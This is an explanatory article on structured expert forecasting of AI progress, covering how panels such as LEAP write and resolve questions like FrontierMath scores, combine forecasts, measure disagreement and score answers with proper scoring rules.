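# Structured Expert Forecasting of AI Capability Growth

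## How a structured forecasting exercise works

Structured expert forecasting gathers usable predictions from people who know something about a subject and disagree about where it is heading. The organisers write questions whose answers can be checked later, ask each member of a panel for a forecast, the reasons for it and how uncertain they are, combine the forecasts, and eventually compare them with what happened. Many versions add a round of discussion, after which everyone forecasts again. Modern forecasting research developed around attempts to make US intelligence reports more useful, and researchers have recently applied its methods to artificial intelligence.

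Claims about AI progress are often too vague to check. Someone who says "AI will soon reach human level" can decide afterwards what "human level" meant, so almost no outcome would prove them wrong. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than anything the experts know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

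When one expert gives a precise number, such as "75% by 2030", listeners can't tell whether the expert extended a trend line, reasoned from the design of current systems, or guessed. They also can't tell whether 50% would surprise the expert or seem quite likely.

### From question to first forecasts

One question can illustrate the whole procedure: what is the highest score an AI model will reach on FrontierMath by a given date? FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. It consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, which typically take a specialist hours or days. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath and reported when the benchmark launched that models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

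Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put this question to a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked panelists for the best score by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, and told them that the record in April 2025 was 19%. They also set the resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what outcome counts, by what date and according to which source. The question "resolves" when someone applies those rules. Here the source is Epoch AI's own reported score on the three original tiers of difficulty, excluding a harder fourth tier that Epoch AI was adding at the time.

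Such rules mostly cover things that might go wrong. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores, at least three outside specialists help settle the answer. If a model has seen the problems in training, the organisers may adjust or disqualify its score. If someone changes the problems, the organisers commission a test on the old version. This last rule soon mattered, because Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of problems had errors. Scores on the corrected version were higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a forecaster who had the old test in mind could lose or gain points because the test was edited.

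The rules also cover saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones. Murphy and colleagues set the threshold at 90%. Testers may lose interest in a saturated benchmark and stop publishing results, so the question needs a fallback for that case too. Saturation is a real risk, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth tier.

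Next the organisers recruit a panel. They choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, which on a question like this might mean machine-learning researchers, employees of AI companies or economists who study technology. They choose superforecasters, people who scored at the top of earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), for their track record. Experts may know which training methods are about to produce gains but have no practice in assigning probabilities, while superforecasters tend to have that practice but know less about the subject. Sempere also worries that superforecasters may rely on habits that win short-term contests, such as assuming that things change slowly, which could be a poor guide to a fast-moving technology over ten years.

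Recruiting panelists with varied views takes some effort, since people tend to recommend those who think like them. Murphy and colleagues let invitees suggest further panelists, and asked each invitee to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

Each panelist then answers alone, before seeing anyone else's forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the answer is a probability. On a question about a quantity, such as a benchmark score, panelists give quantile forecasts, which are values they think the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, a panelist might give 38%, 55% and 70% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the best benchmark score at the end of 2027. This panelist sees a one-in-four chance that the score will be under 38%, a one-in-four chance that it will be over 70%, and even odds that it will be above or below 55%.

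Those odds can also be checked. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if about half of all outcomes land between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. By ordinary statistical standards, it takes well over a hundred resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% of the time or only 60%, and panels on AI rarely have that many.

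Panelists also write a rationale explaining how they arrived at their numbers. On FrontierMath, one expert with a high forecast cited MATH, an older mathematics benchmark on which scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. A panelist with a low forecast thought that high-quality human mathematical reasoning was too scarce to train on. Others disagreed about whether companies would prioritize mathematics. Some expected it to stay a priority because so much research depends on it, while one wrote, "I don't think current companies are focused on solving math". Someone could look for evidence on each of these claims.

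### Combining the answers and measuring agreement

The organisers combine the panel's answers into one aggregate forecast. The simplest aggregate is the median, which has half the answers above it and half below, so a few extreme answers barely change it. The experts' median forecasts for FrontierMath were 31%, 55% and 75% for the three dates.

Those figures alone would not show how uncertain the panelists said they were, so Murphy and colleagues report two kinds of spread. Between-forecaster disagreement is how far apart the panelists' central estimates are, and within-forecaster uncertainty is how wide a range each panelist gives.

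| Best score by the end of | Median central estimate | Middle half of experts' central estimates | Median 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27.3% to 37.5% | 23.3% to 41.3% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41.3% to 70.0% | 38.0% to 70.0% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60.0% to 90.0% | 51.6% to 93.0% |

Each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters both grow the further ahead the forecast is, as they should. These two kinds of spread call for different responses. Suppose everyone on one panel gives a range of 45% to 95%, while on another panel half the members are sure of 50% and the other half are sure of 90%. The two panels' pooled answers cover a similar range. The members of the first panel agree that nobody knows, so discussion is unlikely to help much. Half of the second panel must be badly wrong, and the members may be able to find out which half by comparing reasons.

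### Discussion, revision and scoring

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has no debate stage, so the next steps in this example come from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first estimate alone and write rationales. The organisers collate the answers and run a discussion focused on where the experts differ most. Each expert then receives a summary and gives a second estimate.

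In a FrontierMath exercise, a facilitator would probably spend little time on 2025, where the central estimates are close together, and much more on 2030. The facilitator would look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger question. Suppose the forecasters with low estimates say they would raise them if models could learn from synthetic mathematical data, which is generated by computer instead of written by people. The panel can then debate that narrower question and perhaps turn it into a new forecasting question with a nearer date.

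Discussion can also catch simple mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the rationales from a separate survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Some respondents based their forecasts for a programming benchmark on an outdated record of 55%, when the best score was already about 72%. On another benchmark, some forecast scores above the estimated theoretical maximum. A colleague who read those rationales could have quickly corrected both errors.

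Forecasters may change their answers for bad reasons, because the most senior person in the room sounded sure or because being the outlier is uncomfortable. Holding the second round in private reduces that pressure. Organizers also need to keep the first-round answers so they can later check whether the discussion brought the forecasts closer to the outcome or only closer to each other.

When the date arrives, the organisers apply the resolution criteria and score each forecast. Forecasting researchers use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score when they report their true beliefs. If panelists instead earned points whenever the outcome fell inside their range, their best strategy would be to answer "between 0% and 100%" every time. Even under proper scoring rules, prizes for accuracy can hinder discussion because, as Sempere points out, a competitor has little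 reason to share a useful fact with rivals. One remedy is to put forecasters in teams.

The forecasts for the end of 2025 can already be compared with a result. The AI Digest settled its own version of the FrontierMath question at 40.7%, about ten points above the experts' median of 31% but just inside the typical range in the table. The result for the end of 2030 is still years away. By asking about several dates at once, researchers can see who forecasts the near ones well. They hope this will help them judge whose later forecasts to trust, but whether it does is an open question.

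### Accuracy, disagreement and consensus

People run these exercises for at least three reasons, and a procedure that serves one can undermine another. Some want an accurate forecast, though nobody can judge its accuracy until the question resolves. Others want to map disagreement by recording who expects what and which beliefs explain the differences. Sarma and colleagues favour this for policy work because they think decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. They write that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus". Others want consensus, a figure the whole group will support, because a committee needs something to plan around.

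A hypothetical panel of five shows how discussion can bring forecasters closer together without making their combined forecast more accurate. Before discussion, the members expect scores of 40%, 55%, 60%, 75% and 90%. Afterwards, they expect 57%, 59%, 60%, 62% and 64%. The range has narrowed from 50 percentage points to 7, but the median is still 60%. If the score turns out to be 85%, the median is off by 25 points in both rounds, and anyone who sees only the final round won't know that one member first forecast 90%.

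Agreement is weak evidence of truth because forecasters' errors are seldom independent. Panelists read the same papers and look at the same charts, and many learned the same lessons from the last wave of hype. If all of them lack the same piece of information, asking more of them won't supply it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives an example from a large 2022 tournament. Domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models went on to achieve on three AI benchmarks, while superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups underestimated progress, and no average of the two could have done better than the experts alone. Because the three benchmarks test related skills, these results are weak evidence about who forecasts well in general, but they do show that two differently chosen groups can err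 in the same direction.

### Polls, markets and single-team models

An ordinary opinion poll collects views once, pays respondents the same whatever they answer, and often leaves the key terms for them to interpret. It also takes less time. Murphy and colleagues note that one well-known American polling panel aims for ten to fifteen minutes per survey, whereas their median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions. Some one-off surveys of AI researchers have come closer to a forecasting exercise by asking for dated forecasts of specific milestones, but they mostly lacked a rule for settling every answer and a plan to go back to the same people.

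In a prediction market, traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a running estimate of the event's probability. Prices can respond to news within minutes, faster than any monthly panel can. On the trading site Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* at one point gave a 57% probability to a final score below 35%, and a 9% probability to a score between 40% and 45%. Nobody can tell from those prices why traders thought so, or whether they were individually unsure or split into two confident groups betting against each other.

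A forecast from one team's model has the opposite strengths. Compute-based models, for instance, project AI capabilities from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. A reader can see the assumptions and test how changing one affects the forecast. But the model's structure is still one team's judgement, and the range it produces usually doesn't account for the possibility that the structure is wrong. Panelists can use such a model in their rationales, and a good one may improve their forecasts. If most of them rely on the same model, though, the panel will appear more united than its evidence warrants.

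## Writing questions that can be settled: cases of failure and repair

Forecasting sites regularly annul questions because nobody can apply the resolution criteria to what happened. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical rate at about 8% on Metaculus, a large site where people curate the questions. They also had an AI system write 1,499 questions and paid an expert forecaster to settle a random hundred by hand. The forecaster annulled three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named source had never published the figure. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the machine-written questions were faulty, though with only three failures the true rate could be from 1% to 8%.

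Those questions ran for about three months at most. The source for a question about AI in 2030 has years to change or disappear, so the failure rate for such questions is probably higher.

### The parts of a question

Every question needs a quantity that someone will count or measure. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Nobody officially reports that share. Murphy and colleagues estimated a starting value of 0.27% by dividing about 36,000 daily rides by Waymo, then the only such service, by roughly 13.6 million daily rides nationwide. Whoever settles the question may have to do a similar division, and a poor estimate of the national total would change the answer.

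Yes-or-no questions, unlike quantile forecasts, also need a threshold. It should be set at a level the panel is unsure will be reached, since the organisers learn very little from a question that everyone answers with 99%.

Cutoff dates can be ambiguous. For trips taken in 2027, the LEAP rules set a data "cutoff date of Jan 1, 2028", which could limit either the trips that count or the reports that are accepted. Companies usually publish full-year figures some weeks after the year ends, so the second reading would usually exclude those figures.

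Question writers also need to specify the source that will settle the question and, for AI capabilities, who may run the test and with what resources. A system that needs a million dollars of computing to do an afternoon's work is "able" to do it only in a weak sense. In one LEAP question, a capability counted only if the computing cost no more than a human professional's salary for the same amount of time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later wave in which the ceiling was five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A system that cost three times as much as a person would pass only under the later rule.

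Finally, the organisers need a fallback in case the source disappears, like the outside specialists who stand ready to settle the FrontierMath question.

The following invented example uses these parts to turn the claim that AI will be able to do research mathematics into a question.

1. **"AI will be able to do research mathematics."** Someone who believes this could point to a system that checks a minor step in a proof. Someone who doesn't could hold out for a new branch of mathematics.

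2. **"AI will prove open problems."** This describes an event, but open problems come in every size, and AI systems have already proved some. The question has its answer before anyone forecasts.

3. **"By 31 December 2029, AI systems will prove at least 20 of the 50 problems on a list that three named mathematicians publish on 1 January 2027."** Now there is a quantity, a threshold and a date. But a person might supply the key idea for each proof, or a company might spend $50 million on one problem.

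4. **"The system must work from the statement of the problem, with no human hints and at most $10,000 of computing per problem. A proof counts if the proof-checking software Lean accepts it and two of the three mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem."** This covers the source, the tester and the resources. The second condition matters because software can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

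5. **"If a person proves a listed problem first, the organisers replace it from a reserve list published on the same day. If nobody has tested a system on the list by December 2029, the organisers test the best model on public sale. If a mathematician can't serve, the other two choose a replacement."**

The last version can be settled, but it is narrower than the original claim. Much of research mathematics consists of deciding which problems deserve attention, and here mathematicians have already chosen the problems. This version is also longer, so a panelist answering five or six questions in one sitting may skim it.

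### Sources that disappear

One question in the AI Digest's 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion from "medium" to "high" in its Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company rates the dangers of its own models. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The question had no good fallback for this, and Epoch AI reports that it ended without an answer.

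OpenAI was both the subject of this question and its only source. Some forecasters spent their effort guessing whether the company would want to admit to a higher risk, which is separate from whether its models had become more persuasive. The AI Digest could have copied the existing definition of "high" into the question and named outside experts to apply it if OpenAI stopped using it. This would have only partly fixed the question, because the experts would have needed test results that OpenAI might not publish.

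### Baselines that are wrong or out of date

Organisers usually show forecasters the current value of the quantity they are forecasting. This saves time and keeps forecasters from starting from very different estimates, but an error in that value can affect the whole panel's forecasts.

LEAP panelists saw a baseline of 2% for the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The panelists' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the original baseline but only a little over four times the revised one. Panelists who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% with the revised baseline, while those who estimated the 2030 share directly would have had no reason to change their answer. The median can't show how many panelists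 reasoned in each way, although their rationales might.

The width of the revised range should worry forecasters more than the revision itself. The top of the range is about four times the bottom, so economists were uncertain about the present by a factor of about four, before anyone tried to forecast five years ahead.

LEAP's question on employment contained a copying error. The table of blue-collar jobs showed a total of 4,530,000 for May 2024, which was the white-collar total. The blue-collar jobs in the table add up to about 4,178,000. The growth rate printed underneath, 2.67%, was correct, but anyone who calculated it from the printed totals would have got 11%.

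The AI Digest survey used an outdated baseline for revenue, but this explains only a small part of the forecasters' error. The survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI tested the effect of the old baseline by applying the faster growth that forecasters commonly assumed, a tripling, to the newer figure, which gives only $19.2 billion.

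A baseline can go out of date while a survey is still open. The eighth LEAP wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but some panelists may have given their forecasts without knowing that the record had just doubled. Organisers can record the time of each forecast and compare those made before and after such news.

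### Different readings of the same question

In LEAP's third wave, panelists forecast what percentage of weekly instructional hours US pupils would spend using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues had vetted their questions extensively, but panelists still read this one in opposing ways, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

The wording leaves room for disagreement. If a teacher uses an AI tool to run a lesson for the whole class, are the pupils using it? If a pupil has reading software open for an hour and asks it for help twice, does the whole hour count? Two people picturing the same classroom could answer 5% and 40%.

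The writer of a question knows what it is supposed to mean and so tends to miss such problems. Before the panel sees the question, a few outsiders could explain in their own words what they would count. Bosse and colleagues automated a related check by having separate AI agents rate each draft for ambiguity and for whether anyone could settle it. Only 1,499 of 14,073 drafts passed these checks, a general quality check and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters then reviewed 149 of these and judged 12 too ambiguous or flawed to settle.

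Organisers can sometimes detect misread questions afterwards by reading forecasters' rationales. The AI Digest asked about annualised revenue, the current rate of income scaled up to a full year, which in a growing company is higher than the year's actual total. Epoch AI read the 33 rationales to see whether forecasters had confused the two. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full-year total, and 22 were too vague to tell. Organisers who want to catch misreadings this way may need to ask panelists directly which quantity they forecast.

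A more serious confusion affected LEAP's broadest question about AI progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most areas. The organisers asked what percentage of LEAP panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. But they reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as if they had asked each expert how likely that scenario was.

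Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem on an online forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario would answer 30%, and so would someone who is 99% sure. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal examined how far a forecaster's answer could be from their own view of AI.

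In a simplified version of the calculation, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise, because some colleagues will overestimate progress. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP grades single-number answers by squared error, so this average is the best answer. If the organisers graded by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. So a panelist who believes 23% could correctly answer 35% or 20%, depending on a scoring rule that few people would think about during a survey.

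Murphy and colleagues corrected the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't fix answers from people who misread the question. One superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and others probably did too, since the three scenarios fill more than three pages. Nobody knows how many answers were probabilities and how many were estimates of the share of panelists.

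Bouchard also complained that the "slow" scenario assumed too much progress, an objection that would apply even to a clearer version. The scenario already included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less than that had no scenario to choose, and such an ambitious "slow" option may have nudged everyone towards thinking fast progress was normal.

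### The same people, asked in different words

The large 2022 tournament mentioned earlier was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which teams debated questions about threats to humanity. The organisers later sent participants a follow-up survey. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the tournament and survey answers. The superforecasters gave very different dates and probabilities for several things that people often call "human-level AI".

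| Outcome | What had to happen | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answers questions across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns a difficult Atari game quickly | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
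| AGI, in the follow-up survey | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI, in the follow-up survey | World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

Most of these differences could be reasonable. A machine might pass all four tests for "advanced AI" decades before it could replace a plumber, and even very capable machines might not make the world economy grow by 15% in a year. The conditions also differed. Forecasters in the tournament worked in teams and could win prizes for accuracy, while those in the follow-up survey worked alone and without prizes. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while the survey was under way.

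Some answers in the follow-up survey contradict each other. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070. They also gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, which is the same event with thirty more years to happen. The inconsistency was larger among the experts, whose medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions and each was consistent, the median for the later date couldn't be lower. The label "transformative AI" may have raised the 2070 estimates, or people may have answered quickly without comparing the two questions.

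The form of the answer also mattered. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, a deadline two years earlier. The figures for experts were 61% and 36%. It seems that many people will agree with a statement they consider less likely than not, so polls that measure only agreement could overstate how many experts expect AGI.

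There was an even larger gap in a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Sarma and colleagues cite. The median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, even though a job is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task better should be able to do every job.

### Which questions are worth asking

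A clear question can still be useless if its answer comes too late. Policymakers may care about what AI will do in 2050, but they can't wait until then to learn who was right. They need questions that can be settled sooner and whose answers would change what they think about 2050.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding such questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from nearer events and shows how much each would raise or lower the chance of a distant outcome. Here the outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability for the outcome. Then they brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date and would change that probability a lot, picked the best one, and gave a new probability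 assuming it had happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates.

A separate team wrote the resolution criteria, so the interviewees didn't have to. The team drafted several versions of each idea and looked for cases in which a question would resolve "yes" when the interviewee would have said "no", and the reverse. They also considered how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. The team produced 75 questions this way.

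Next, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view of the larger question.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI systems will produce most new mathematics by 2035. The forecaster also gives a 50% chance that AI will prove 20 of the 50 listed problems by the end of 2029. A "yes" on this nearer question would raise the forecaster's estimate on the larger one to 60%, and a "no" would lower it to 20%. Because the forecaster considers both answers equally likely, these two estimates must average 40% for the forecasts to be consistent, and they do.

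The researchers measure the size of each move with a formula called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a move from probability p to probability q, it is

q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving from 40% to 60% gives 0.117 bits, and moving from 40% to 20% gives 0.132. Each move is 50% likely, so the nearer question's value of information is the average, about 0.125 bits. The most any question could be worth to this forecaster is 0.971 bits, the value of learning the answer to the larger question. The nearer question is therefore worth about 12.8% of the maximum.

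Now compare a more dramatic event: by the end of 2029 a leading university closes its mathematics department and gives AI as the reason.

| | 20 of 50 problems proved | Department closes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 50% | 2% |
| Forecast for 2035 if it happens | 60% | 95% |
| Forecast for 2035 if it doesn't | 20% | 38.9% |
| Value of information | 0.125 bits | 0.021 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 12.8% | 2.1% |

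The closure would be far more startling, but it almost certainly won't happen, and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from its absence. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The question writers sometimes loosened the conditions to make an event more probable.

Expressing a question's value as a share of the maximum makes it easier to compare forecasters. A forecaster who starts with a probability of one in a million has very little uncertainty to remove, so even an excellent question will have a tiny value in bits.

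The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

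A ninefold difference can still be small in absolute terms. The best question in the study, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, was worth 6.3% of the maximum on average. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would solve the alignment of superintelligent AI, was worth 0.28%. The platform questions were easy to beat because platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. The ratings came from only eight people, who were fairly sceptical of AI risk and made some of their forecasts in under a minute.

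The measure depends on who does the rating. Experts in the study were more interested in whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions, while superforecasters put more weight on concrete harms. Forecasters may also be wrong about what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether people update as they predicted.

### What can be counted and what matters

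The easiest questions to settle are often the least interesting. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, ranks questions by importance with one to three stars. The number of chip factories that the manufacturer TSMC will own outside Taiwan by 2030 is easy to count, and that question gets one star. The fraction of labour that AI will automate gets three. To settle that question, somebody would have to consider all the work people did in 2023 and estimate how many fewer hours the same output would take in a later year. According to the list, this might need a small research project. Some other three-star questions are marked as possibly unresolvable, including how long it will take to go from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%.

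One remedy is a resolution council, a group that agrees to investigate a question when its date arrives and give its best estimate. The list proposes one to estimate how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040, which the government probably won't disclose. A council could also judge whether an AI system could have done something that nobody bothered to try. This would let forecasting tournaments use many questions that they otherwise couldn't.

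A council needs members who will still do the work in 2040, and forecasters have to guess how those members will think. For some questions, the council wouldn't know any more than the forecasters do. One example from the list is how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover a particular training run created. If nothing bad happens, the council still can't observe how close the world came to either outcome.

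Some organisers have relied on a single judge instead. The question about Bostrom is an example, and because it runs to 2100, it needs a rule for what happens after his death. McCaslin and colleagues also used a single judge for an interviewee's idea about "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category the researcher Joe Carlsmith defined. Their question resolves "yes" if Carlsmith is at least 90% confident by 2030 that such a system exists, with a panel of experts as the fallback. This keeps the original idea, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's standards as well as the technology.

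Murphy and colleagues prefer to resolve LEAP questions with published data or commissioned research. Where there is none, they plan to ask LEAP's panelists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value. If that can't settle a question either, they may compare each person's forecast with those of other participants.

Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, defended this approach in the argument over the scenario question. He imagined a stubborn panelist called Bob who will describe progress as rapid whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will conclude, and the organisers can reward him for getting it right. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error in one question did little damage. titotal accepted that, but replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view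 of AI from his view of the panel. One person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they think the panel answers at random.

titotal's proposal is to ask panelists directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask what they expect the panel to conclude. The organisers can grade only the prediction about the panel, but they would also learn what people believe. This seems clearly better than asking only about the panel, at the cost of some extra time.

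In its eighth wave, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panelists would agree that AGI exists. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. But a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary used a different standard, defining AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

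The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI had occurred. The median forecast for the year of agreement, assuming it happened by then, was 2050. The summary's heading shortened this to a median forecast that AGI would occur by 2050, omitting both the panel's vote and the condition that agreement be reached before 2100. Someone who held both median views would give a 40% chance (half of 80%) of agreement by 2050. Their probability would reach 50% after 2050, and before 2065 if they also shared the panel's median 75th percentile.

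## The mathematics of scoring, combining and measuring agreement

A scoring rule affects what forecasters report as well as who wins. As LEAP's scenario question showed, the best answer for a forecaster with a given set of beliefs can differ from one rule to another. Organisers therefore have to choose a rule and tell the panel what it is before they collect any forecasts.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

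Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper if misreporting always makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better. The forecaster therefore expects

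q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The term (p − q)² is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 90% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. (Some authors also add the squared error on "no", which doubles every score.)

The term q(1 − q) is largest when q is 50%, so even a perfect forecaster gets worse scores on uncertain questions than on easy ones. Organisers can therefore compare raw scores only between people who answered the same questions.

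Penalizing the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome encourages people to claim certainty, even though it seems a natural rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery found a similar effect in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure. Each forecast came from five runs of a model, and the runs were too close together. Their typical spread was only 2.13 millibars, while the typical error was 3.30. Under four proper rules, the forecasts scored best when the researchers multiplied the spread by 1.62 to 2.41. Under two improper rules, they scored best when the researchers shrank the spread to 5% or 2% of its original size, which made already overconfident forecasts far more so.

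Proper scoring rules differ in how they treat rare events. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01% gets just under 1. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 9.2 for the 0.01% one. It is infinite for a forecast of 0%. A tournament that uses the Brier score therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to work out whether a catastrophe has a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

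Prizes can undo the honesty that a proper scoring rule encourages. Murphy and colleagues warn that large rewards for top performers can push people towards extreme forecasts. Suppose a hundred people all believe an event is 70% likely, and only the best score wins money. If they all report 70%, they tie, but if one of them reports 100% instead, that person has a 70% chance of winning outright.

### Scoring a numerical forecast

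For quantile forecasts, Murphy and colleagues use the pinball score. Let α be the level of the quantile (0.25 for the 25th percentile), r the forecast and x the outcome. The penalty is

α × (x − r) if the outcome is above the forecast, and

(1 − α) × (r − x) if it is below.

For a 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for every point by which the outcome falls short of the forecast and 0.25 for every point by which it exceeds the forecast. More generally, if a forecaster slightly raises r, the forecast for quantile level α, each extra point adds 1 − α to the penalty when the outcome is below r and subtracts α when it is above. If P is the chance that the outcome falls below r, the expected penalty is lowest when these effects balance, at (1 − α)P = α(1 − P). This gives P = α, so the best forecast is the quantile the organisers asked for.

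The panelist from the first section gave 38%, 55% and 70% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2027. If the outcome is 60%, the penalties are 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which total 10.5. If it is 80%, they are 10.5, 12.5 and 7.5, which total 30.5.

The penalties on the two outer quantiles also give a score for the range between them. Their sum, multiplied by four, equals the width of the range plus four times the distance by which the outcome missed it. If the outcome is 80%, this panelist's range scores 32 + 4 × 10 = 72. A range of 0% to 100% would always score 100.

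Forecast ranges should be judged on more than how often they contain the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods, and each method's ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average (3.79 units wide) had a worse penalty than one with ranges 4.00 units wide (10.64 versus 9.55), because its ranges were narrowest when the outcome was hardest to predict.

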